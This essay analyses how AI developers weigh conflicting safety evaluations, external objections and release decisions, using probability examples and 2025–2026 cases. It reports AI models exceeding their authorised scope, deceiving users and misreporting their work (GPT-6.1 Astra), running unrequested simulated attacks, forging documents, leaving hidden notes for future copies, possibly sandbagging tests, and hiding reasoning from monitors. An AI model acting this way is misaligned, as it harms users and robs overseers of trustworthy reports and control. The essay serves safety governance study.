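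0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

That is more than seven times the 2.7% the developer would have calculated, and more tests of the same kind can never bring it below 20%.

Gates that share errors flag fewer safe models in total. Suppose that each gate flags 5% of safe models. If the errors are independent, ten gates together flag about 40% of safe models. Now suppose that 3% of safe models fail every gate, perhaps because they have an odd writing style that every automated grader misreads, and that each gate's other false alarms are independent. Ten gates then flag only about 21%, because more of the false alarms fall on the same models.

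| Number of gates | Misses, independent errors | Misses, shared blind spot | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 20.0% | 40.1% | 21.2% |

If a long series of gates produces few false alarms, the tests could be good, or they could overlap so much that most of them add nothing. An additional test would be more useful if it failed for different reasons than the others, even if it were less accurate on its own. Examples include a study of the model's internal activity or records of real use.

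Evaluation awareness is the likeliest shared blind spot at the moment, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

### Deferring

A developer that defers chooses the evaluator or test it trusts most for a given question and accepts that result instead of combining it with the others. The difficulty is deciding what should justify that trust.

A developer could defer to the most accurate evaluator. Suppose that one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, independently of each other. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the weaker two. However, accuracy is hard to establish, because measuring how often an evaluator catches dangerous models requires models that are known to be dangerous, and there are few. Developers can partly solve this by training a model to have a hidden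 ability or bad habit and checking which evaluators find it, though a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. An evaluator's general record is also a poor guide to the accuracy of a test it had to rush, as Apollo Research did when it had three days with Astra.

The argument for deferring to the most independent evaluator is that it loses no revenue if the release is late and brings tests the developer did not write or train against. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out simulated supply-chain attacks without authorisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If OpenAI had agreed in advance to defer to the institute on this question, it would have judged Astra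 worse than Sol.

Independent evaluators have less time and access than the developer, and they may also disagree with each other, as they did about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology capabilities. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on those for the High threshold and slightly better on those for Critical. According to thezvi's summary of the outside results, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some improvements and some declines, and two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. A developer that committed only to trusting outside evaluators could still choose the result it liked. To prevent this, it has to name the evaluator it will rely on, and the question that evaluator will answer, before the results arrive.

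Even an evaluator independent of the company can get misleading results if the model recognises its tests. The blogger thezvi suspects that Astra recognised the biology tests and scored lower as a result, whether deliberately or not, though the tests may instead have measured different skills. If thezvi is right, the low scores are weak evidence of the model's real ability, and Sequitur's higher result deserves more weight than an average or a majority vote would give it.

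Deferring to the most cautious evaluator is a form of gating, because any one evaluator can stop the release. Like other gating, it misses few unsafe models but raises many false alarms. If each of ten independent evaluators wrongly flags 5% of safe models, together they will stop about 40% of them. The rule also lets the evaluator with the lowest threshold for raising an alarm decide, even if that person would flag every model. And since developers mostly choose who tests their models, it gives them a reason not to invite strict evaluators back. Deferring makes most sense when a miss would be catastrophic, a false alarm would delay release by only a few weeks, and the developer can't drop an evaluator for being strict. Disputes between people also raise questions of authority and access that can't be resolved by calculating error rates.

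### Weighing each result by the quality of its test

None of the three rules accounts for how good each test is, which the developer often knows at least roughly. A test's quality can be described by its sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe models it passes.

Take an invented model that has a 20% chance of being dangerous before any testing, based on experience with similar models. It passes a weak test with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, then fails a better one with a sensitivity of 0.8 and the same specificity. One pass and one fail might seem to cancel out and leave the chance at 20%. Counting 1,000 such models shows that they don't:

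| | Dangerous | Safe | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Passed the weak test | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Passed the weak test, then failed the better one | 64 | 72 | 47% |

The weak test passes 80 of the 200 dangerous models (40%) and 720 of the 800 safe ones (90%). Of the models that pass, the better test flags 64 of the 80 dangerous ones (80%) and 72 of the 720 safe ones (10%). So 136 models pass the weak test but are flagged by the better one, and 64 of them are dangerous.

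The same calculation is quicker with odds. A test result multiplies the odds of danger by its likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is for a dangerous model divided by how probable it is for a safe one:

0.25 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.8 / 0.1) ≈ 0.89

These odds correspond to a probability of 0.89 / 1.89, or 47%. Passing the weak test cuts the odds by a little more than half, while failing the better test multiplies them by eight. The failure is stronger evidence because a safe model rarely fails the better test, but a dangerous model often passes the weak one.

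The better test is only part of the explanation. Even if both tests had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, one pass and one fail would leave the chance that the model is dangerous at 31%. A pass and a fail from equally good tests cancel exactly only when sensitivity equals specificity (or when the tests are worthless). Capability tests tend to have lower sensitivity than specificity because weak elicitation can let many dangerous models pass, so a fail usually deserves more weight than a pass.

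This also helps with the biology case from the discussion of the frameworks, in which the model scores below the threshold on two tests and above it on one, and a laboratory study is unfinished. If the two low scores come from weak tests like the one above and the high score comes from the better one, the chance that the model is dangerous is 28%, which is higher than before any testing, even though a majority vote would clear the model. It would take five independent passes on weak tests to bring the chance below 5% despite the one failure. The unfinished study does not change the figure, because it has not yet produced evidence that the model is dangerous or safe.

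Weighing also differs from averaging when the results agree. If the model had failed both of the original tests, the chance of danger would be 92%. One failure alone would give 60% or 67%, depending on the test, and an average would fall between those two figures.

The 47% depends on figures that developers rarely know well. They have few confirmed dangerous models on which to measure sensitivity, and the starting probability is a judgement. Shared blind spots also affect the result. If every dangerous model that the better test misses also passes the weak test, only 40 dangerous models, instead of 64, would pass the weak test and fail the better one, and the chance would fall from 47% to 36%.

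The decision can be much more certain than the number, though. With these two results and the 5% limit, the developer would have to add safeguards unless it had put the chance of danger below about 1.5% before testing. A developer should try a range of plausible figures and see whether the decision changes. There is no need to settle whether the answer is 36% or 47% if the decision stays the same across that range. If the decision does change, the developer has learned which figure it most needs to measure better.

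### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly in work without human help.

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done. But it was better than earlier models at avoiding "laziness", which means giving up or cutting corners when a task becomes difficult.

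According to Mint, the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. Jain told the newspaper that the model had regressed in both areas, according to Boston 25 News (2026).

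These reasons fit gating best, because the model's improvement on one measure did not make up for its shortfalls on two others. OpenAI was also able to apply separate gates, because it had reported tests of whether the model obeys restrictions separately from tests of whether it deceives users in the system card for GPT-6 Astra.

Gating was also the right rule for this conflict. If a model is willing to exceed its authority, persistence makes it more likely to get past obstacles that would otherwise stop it. Averaging the results would have counted that persistence in the model's favour.

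The two failures also compound. Suppose an older model exceeds its scope in 2% of tasks and hides this a quarter of the time, so the user is unaware of a breach in 0.5% of tasks. If a new model exceeds its scope in 4% of tasks and hides this half the time, each rate has doubled, but the share of tasks with a hidden breach has quadrupled to 2%.

The published reasons don't prove that OpenAI used gates. A weighted average could have produced the same decision if honesty and scope had enough weight. For example, a gain of 20 points on persistence and losses of 5 points each on honesty and scope would be a net loss if honesty and scope each had three times the weight of persistence. Jain also spoke of a "trade-off" between staying within scope and avoiding laziness, which sounds more like balancing than gating. Most likely, the trade-off describes the problem OpenAI faces in training a model,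 while the bar describes what it requires for release. To tell the two rules apart, we would need to know whether an even larger gain in persistence could have led OpenAI to release the model, and Jain doesn't address that in the quoted remarks.

The company was under other pressures besides the test results. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* notes that it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Without these pressures, the company might have been more likely to release a model with the same results.

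OpenAI does not gate releases on every safety measure. It released GPT-6 Astra even though the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, citing better behaviour in alignment tests. This trade-off is questionable because weaker monitoring makes the good behaviour harder to verify. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1. According to thezvi's account of the system card, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports to users.

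This weakness resembles one of the two that stopped GPT-6.1. The decisions may still be consistent, since GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring in the meantime. But outsiders can only check this if they know the threshold and how far each model was from it, and a developer that doesn't disclose its threshold has almost as much freedom as one that makes a general judgement.

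### Which rule suits which conflict

| Kind of conflict | Suitable rule | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one test give different scores | Average, with larger rounds counting for more | Make sure that the checkpoint and set-up were the same |
| The same test gives different scores with weak and strong elicitation | Use the highest score | Add a margin for better tools later |
| Experts give different probabilities | Share the reasons, then take the plain mean if the harm is severe | Choose the formula before seeing the estimates |
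| Different tests of one hazard disagree | Weigh each result by the quality of its test | Look for shared blind spots |
| A model is safe on one hazard and dangerous on another | Gate each hazard | Limit the total risk as well |
| A model becomes more useful but less honest or obedient | Gate honesty and obedience | Publish where the gates are |
| One evaluator had far better access or a much better method | Defer to that evaluator on that question only | Name the evaluator in advance |

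Most releases involve several of these conflicts at once, so a developer will need more than one rule. It can average the repeated runs of each test, then weigh the different tests for each hazard, and finally apply a gate to each hazard. The order matters because gating every run would stop many safe models by chance, and if the developer averaged across hazards after the gates, good results in cyber could offset a failure in biology.

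The developer should also write down its rule for combining the results before they arrive. Otherwise, it can choose whichever average supports its preference for releasing or waiting. For example, estimates of 1%, 1% and 40% have a geometric mean of about 3% and a plain mean of 14%.

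## When outside evaluators or staff disagree with the developer

Rules for combining results work on scores, but people who disagree about a release usually disagree about more than scores. They have seen different evidence, had different access to the model, and stand to lose different things if the release goes badly or comes late. A developer can't check an experienced tester's impression that something is wrong by rerunning it, as it could with an odd test result. An outside evaluator may be mistaken only because nobody told it that the model had changed since it ran its tests.

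People can also agree on every figure and still disagree about the release. One person may think unauthorised attacks in 12% of simulated runs are tolerable with good safeguards, while another does not. More testing won't resolve that disagreement, so it helps to establish early whether an objection is about a fact or about how much risk is acceptable. The formal decision-makers have to settle objections about acceptable risk themselves.

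### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The company explained what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

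Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good.
- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who had talked to the model at length thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The testers were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly identified sycophancy. Staff had discussed that risk for some time, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, mainly because the users who had tried the model liked it.

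The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI concluded that releasing the model had been a mistake and that the testers had noticed a problem its other tests missed. The two favourable results were much weaker evidence than they seemed. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and the A/B tests measured user approval, which a sycophantic model seeks, so a more sycophantic model might have scored even higher.

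OpenAI then decided to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates.

The rule does not specify how much unease is enough to block a launch. Suppose 20 testers try each update, and each has a 5% chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless one. If their reactions are independent, about 64% of harmless updates (1 − 0.95^20) will make at least one tester uneasy. Blocking all of these would be impractical, but ignoring lone objectors would repeat the mistake, so OpenAI needed a quick way to find out whether the testers were right.

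### How to handle an objection

Four steps make this easier:

1. **Record the objection before the decision.** The objector writes down the concern, the evidence for it and how confident they are. Otherwise, people may later remember a vague worry as a clear warning, or forget it altogether.
2. **Name the evidence that would change each side's mind.** OpenAI's testers could have asked for 100 conversations in which a user proposes a bad plan, with the old and new versions both replying. If the new version endorsed the plans no more often, the testers would withdraw the objection. If it endorsed them much more often, the team would hold the update.
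3. **Answer in writing.** The decision-maker responds to the objection itself. "The A/B tests were positive" would not have answered a concern about something that the A/B tests could not measure.
4. **Publish both the objection and the answer,** leaving out only details that would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. Outsiders can then see who turned out to be right, and whether the developer tends to override good objections.

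The second step is the hardest and the most useful. If neither side can name a result that would change its mind, the two sides probably disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and further tests would only delay the decision.

Anthropic already does some of this. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it sends internal criticism of each Risk Report to the decision-makers before they approve it, and to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. A year earlier, it had published criticism of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) by releasing the report with an internal review and one by METR. The report concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models acting against human intentions was very low but not fully negligible. For its review, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of the internal review and written answers to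 questions, and it interviewed key employees.

### Apollo Research and an early version of Claude Opus 4

Outside evaluators sometimes object to a version that the developer does not intend to release. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for strategic deception in the spring of 2025. Apollo put the model in scenarios where deceiving people would help it achieve a goal, and sometimes instructed it to pursue the goal at any cost.

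According to Anthropic's system card for the model, Apollo advised against using the checkpoint inside or outside the company because it schemed and deceived at such high rates. In some runs, the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malicious software. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic agreed with much of this. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and thought it happened largely because the checkpoint was too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic had not yet applied its main fixes for that problem. It continued training, released a later version in May 2025, and published Apollo's advice in the system card.

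But Anthropic did not fully repeat Apollo's tests on the final version. It considered many of the scenarios too artificial to show how risky the model would be in real use, and relied on similar tests of its own. It concluded from these that the final model was much less extreme, though possibly still as prone to such behaviour as some earlier Claude models. This reply is only partly convincing, because an artificial scenario can still show whether a model's behaviour has changed between two checkpoints, even if it is a poor guide to how much harm the model would do. Running Apollo's tests again would have been the most direct way to answer the objection.

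### The UK AI Security Institute and GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI had already found that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 12% of simulated runs, and was still investigating. AISI reported a further result on 28 September, which TNW described in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust, for example by hiding malicious code in a widely used package.

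AISI tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with only 100 runs of each model, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

The classifiers might have stopped some of these attacks, so the figures do not measure how often the released product would attack someone. But they are evidence against OpenAI's claim that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its scope.

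AISI published the result 25 days after the release began. By then, the result could affect only whether OpenAI kept offering the model and how it built the next one. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day AISI published the result, but that does not show that the finding influenced the decision. Before the release, OpenAI could have asked AISI what it had seen so far and when its results would be ready, then explained publicly why it would or wouldn't wait.

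### METR and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

In the autumn of 2026, METR reviewed two chapters of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and the other on AI that automates AI research.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

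METR (2026) had taken a similar position in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a badly aligned model, and it thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. Anthropic had shown METR five passages that were redacted from the public version, and METR also received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes, but readers still need to know how much this should lower their confidence.

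A reviewer can have good reason to criticise a method while accepting its conclusion. The reviewer may accept the conclusion because of other evidence, such as months of uneventful use, which will not be available for the next model. A developer that keeps the same weak method could then wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

METR had far more access for its second review, with four researchers spending 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that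 the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The dispute is partly about measurement. Under Anthropic's policy, progress has accelerated dramatically if it is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. The policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms together normally improve by a factor of 9 each year. Twice the rate of progress means two years' improvement in one, which is a factor of:

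9² = 81

thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In the policy's example, that range runs from 9^1.3, or about 17, to 9³, or 729. The central estimate is right at the threshold, but the true value could be well below or far above it. The estimate also describes October, so progress may have been slower in July. METR's statement that the models had "plausibly" crossed a threshold fits this uncertainty. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further, writing that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

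Anthropic's policy requires a full external review if the company concludes that a model has crossed the automated research threshold and the public Risk Report is heavily redacted. But Anthropic itself decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the report is heavily redacted. So when others disagree with Anthropic, the company's own view determines whether it must have the disagreement reviewed externally. The Trust can also request a review at any time, although thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

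Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster. That is a serious reason, because publishing the redacted facts could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, without much evidence for either.

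The second review also came 113 days after the date it covered. Anthropic had released newer models by then, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Doubts among employees

Employees often know more than any outside evaluator. They can see unreleased models, failed experiments and the pressure to meet a deadline. They also have more to lose by objecting, since the company pays their salaries and they often own shares in it.

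*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that staff at both companies doubted whether their most powerful internal models could be released safely. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted to stop training new models, and some feared their leaders would put profit before safety.

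OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic is right about internal models, because an AI company's own staff may give a model access to code, computing power and the training of its successors, so not releasing it removes only some of the danger. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed that the company had also limited its own use of a frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

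Two dozen sources show that more than one or two people are worried, but not how common the worry is, because worried employees are more likely to talk to a journalist. Inc. Russia reports that staff are divided, with some expecting technical solutions to keep new models under control, and that outsiders cannot check the claims while the models remain secret. A developer could get much better evidence by surveying, before each release, everyone who worked on the model's evaluations. People should be able to answer anonymously and enter any probability, which would avoid the main faults that METR found in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6.

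Without a good internal process, disagreement may become public only when someone leaves. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, including the one for Astra, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, reports that he thought the companies needed a different culture as well as new rules and laws. A system card presents the company's position, so readers would not normally learn whether the people who wrote it agreed.

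Anthropic's policy gives employees some protection. Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. Anthropic promises to protect the people who make them, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. At least 200 employees also see the final, unredacted Risk Report.

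This channel is for breaches of the policy, though. An employee who thinks the company followed every procedure but still reached the wrong conclusion has no breach to report. They can criticise the Risk Report during the internal review, but many releases happen between reports. A developer should therefore ask for objections before each release and pass them to the board unedited, except for removing objectors' names if they wish.

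### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work on a developer's premises with much the same access as its staff. The arrangement is meant to combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

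METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. For some earlier evaluations, by contrast, METR had to submit its reports to companies for approval. The companies in a pilot in early 2026 could not block its overall report, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

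Other evaluators have weaker rights. In October, SecureBio was on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. By 30 November, Johnson was describing METR, SecureBio and Accenture as having "employee-like access", so either Anthropic had extended that access since October or the description was imprecise.

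Giving an outside evaluator access to records can reveal problems before the evaluator reports anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

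Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to share its assumptions, or avoid harsh conclusions because they want to stay. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, which it also needs for its research. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, to limit leaks, the embedded team must work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation also means that fewer colleagues can question the team's judgement.

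Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank cannot choose its supervisor or send the examiners home. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR's access depends on company policy and that METR has far less independence than bank examiners are required to have.

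### Whether outsiders should have a veto

None of the evaluators in these cases could stop a release. A veto would prevent a developer from ignoring them, but it would also allow a mistaken evaluation to block a release.

In the earlier example of 100 models, the developer's moderate rule clears 2 dangerous models and 72 safe ones. An outside evaluator then examines the cleared models. Because it has less access than the developer, it objects to only half of the dangerous ones, and it wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones. The table gives the average results under different arrangements.

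| Outsider's role | Misses prevented | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | 1 | 7.2 |
| Advice, with the developer following half of all objections at random | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Advice, with the developer following 80% of correct objections and 20% of mistaken ones | 0.8 | 1.4 |

If the developer can't distinguish good objections from bad ones, advice prevents fewer misses than a veto and causes just as many false alarms for each miss prevented. Advice works much better if the developer can tell them apart. In that case, a veto prevents 0.2 more misses than advice but causes 5.8 more false alarms, so it is worth having only if a miss does more than about 29 times as much damage as a false alarm. That may well be true for a model that could help cause a pandemic, but probably not for one that is too flattering.

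The case for an advisory role therefore depends on how well developers judge objections. OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o shows that a company can override a sound objection without bad intent. A published record of past objections and the developer's answers would show whether a particular developer can be trusted to judge them well.

Reviewers' independence matters more when they can veto a release, because a developer that chooses its own reviewers gains more from picking lenient ones. Anthropic's rules for formal external reviews reduce this problem by barring reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and by requiring the Trust to approve the choice. But the pool of experts is small. Mother Jones notes, for example, that a member of OpenAI's board is married to a METR researcher. It would be better to give the veto to a public body that the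 companies do not pay or select, although companies can also influence regulators, and governments have their own reasons to want powerful models released.

An evaluator with a veto also needs enough access to use it well. If Apollo had blocked Astra after its three days of testing, it would have been close to guessing. Someone must also be accountable for bad vetoes. A regulator's decisions can be open to appeal, but users who lose a useful product because of a nonprofit's mistake would have little recourse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block releases, and suggested in November that a federal centre could decide when training should pause.

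Until a public body has that power, a time-limited hold would be a reasonable compromise. An outside evaluator could stop a release for up to 30 days if it gave written reasons and named the test that would settle the matter. After that, the developer could release the model once its board had published an answer. Under its policy, Anthropic already asks formal reviewers to comment within 30 days, but they receive the report at about the same time as the board, after the executives have approved it.

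Such a hold would have let Apollo insist on repeating its tests with the final version of Opus 4. If AISI had requested one for Astra on 3 September, its results would have arrived with five days to spare. But a month is a long delay when competitors are only a few months apart, so each evaluator should have a limited number of holds and save them for its most serious objections.

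## Choosing between release, delay and stronger safeguards

The hypothetical model passed a weak test and failed a better one, leaving a 47% chance that it was dangerous. Its developer can release it as it is, add safeguards first, or hold it back while evaluators run another test. The best choice depends on that probability and on how bad each mistake would be.

### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that releasing the model without extra safeguards does 100 units of damage if it is dangerous and none if it is safe. The safeguards cost 5 units in either case, because they use computing power, take time to build and block some legitimate work. Assume for now that they remove the harm completely. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected costs are:

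- release without extra safeguards: 100 × *p*
- release with safeguards: 5

The two are equal when *p* is 5%, so safeguards are worth adding at any higher probability. In general, the break-even probability is the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they prevent. At 47%, releasing without safeguards has an expected cost of 47, more than nine times their cost.

The harm has to include damage to people outside the company. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage and ignored the rest, the harm in its calculation would fall to 10, the break-even probability would rise to 50%, and it would release this model without safeguards.

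### Whether to wait for another test

A developer may want to test again before it spends anything on safeguards. Suppose that a new test flags 95% of dangerous models and passes 95% of safe ones, and that its errors are independent of those in the earlier tests. The chance that this model passes is:

(0.47 × 0.05) + (0.53 × 0.95) = 0.527

The first term, 0.0235, is the chance that the model is dangerous and passes anyway. Dividing it by 0.527 gives the chance of danger after a pass, which is 4.46%. That is just below the break-even point, so the developer would release the model without the safeguards. If the model failed, the developer would add them. The expected cost of testing first is therefore:

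(0.473 × 5) + (0.527 × 4.46) ≈ 4.7

Adding the safeguards straight away costs 5 units, so this very good test saves only about 0.3 units. Even a perfect test would save no more than 2.65 units, because it could only spare the developer the cost of protecting a safe model. If the safeguards cost 4 units instead of 5, the test would be worth nothing, because the chance of danger after a pass would still be above the new break-even point of 4%, and the developer would add the safeguards whatever the result.

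If each week of delay also causes a loss of 1 unit, a week-long test causes more than three times the loss it prevents, so the developer should add the safeguards and release the model. It can still run the test after release and remove the safeguards if the result is good enough, which keeps much of the test's value without the delay.

### What reverses the result

Safeguards do so much better than the other options here because we assume they work perfectly and impose only a small burden. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and adds the option of not releasing the model at all, which loses 30 units of benefits. The figures for testing first exclude the losses caused by the delay.

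| Assumptions | Best choice without the test | Expected cost | Expected cost if the developer tests first | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards cost 5 and remove all the harm | Add safeguards | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards cost 5 and remove half the harm | Add safeguards | 28.5 | 16.5 | 12.0 |
| Safeguards cost 20 and remove all the harm | Add safeguards | 20.0 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| The harm is 1,000; safeguards cost 5 and remove 90% of it | Withhold the model | 30.0 | 19.2 | 10.8 |

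If the test takes four weeks at 1 unit a week, it is worth waiting for in every case except the first.

If the safeguards are weak, the test is valuable because its result can change the developer's decision. A failed test would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to 94%. Releasing it with safeguards that remove only half the harm would then carry an expected loss of about 52 units, so withholding it would be better. If the safeguards are expensive, the test is valuable because a pass would let the developer skip unnecessary safeguards and save 20 units.

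The last row represents harm that nobody can undo. OpenAI limited the damage from its sycophantic GPT-4o update by withdrawing it within days, but no developer can recall stolen weights or a released pathogen. A larger figure for the harm captures part of this difference. With 1,000 units at stake, even safeguards that stop 90% of the harm leave an expected loss of 47, so the developer should hold the model back.

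Besides the size of the possible harm, another reason to wait is that a premature release may be impossible to reverse, whereas a delayed model can still be released next month. Delay is therefore more useful when the developer expects to learn something soon, and much less useful when no planned test could change the decision.

### Nobody knows these numbers

The obvious objection is that these figures are made up, and real ones would be little better. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes key AI risks as poorly understood and speculative, and says research on managing them could easily take decades to mature. No developer can show that its model would do 100 units of harm, or that the chance is 47% rather than 20%.

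Even very large errors in the estimates may not change the decision, however. In the first example, releasing the model without the safeguards would be the better choice only if they cost more than 47 units, over nine times the estimate of 5. The choice of units doesn't matter either, because the rule uses only the ratio between the cost of the safeguards and the harm they prevent.

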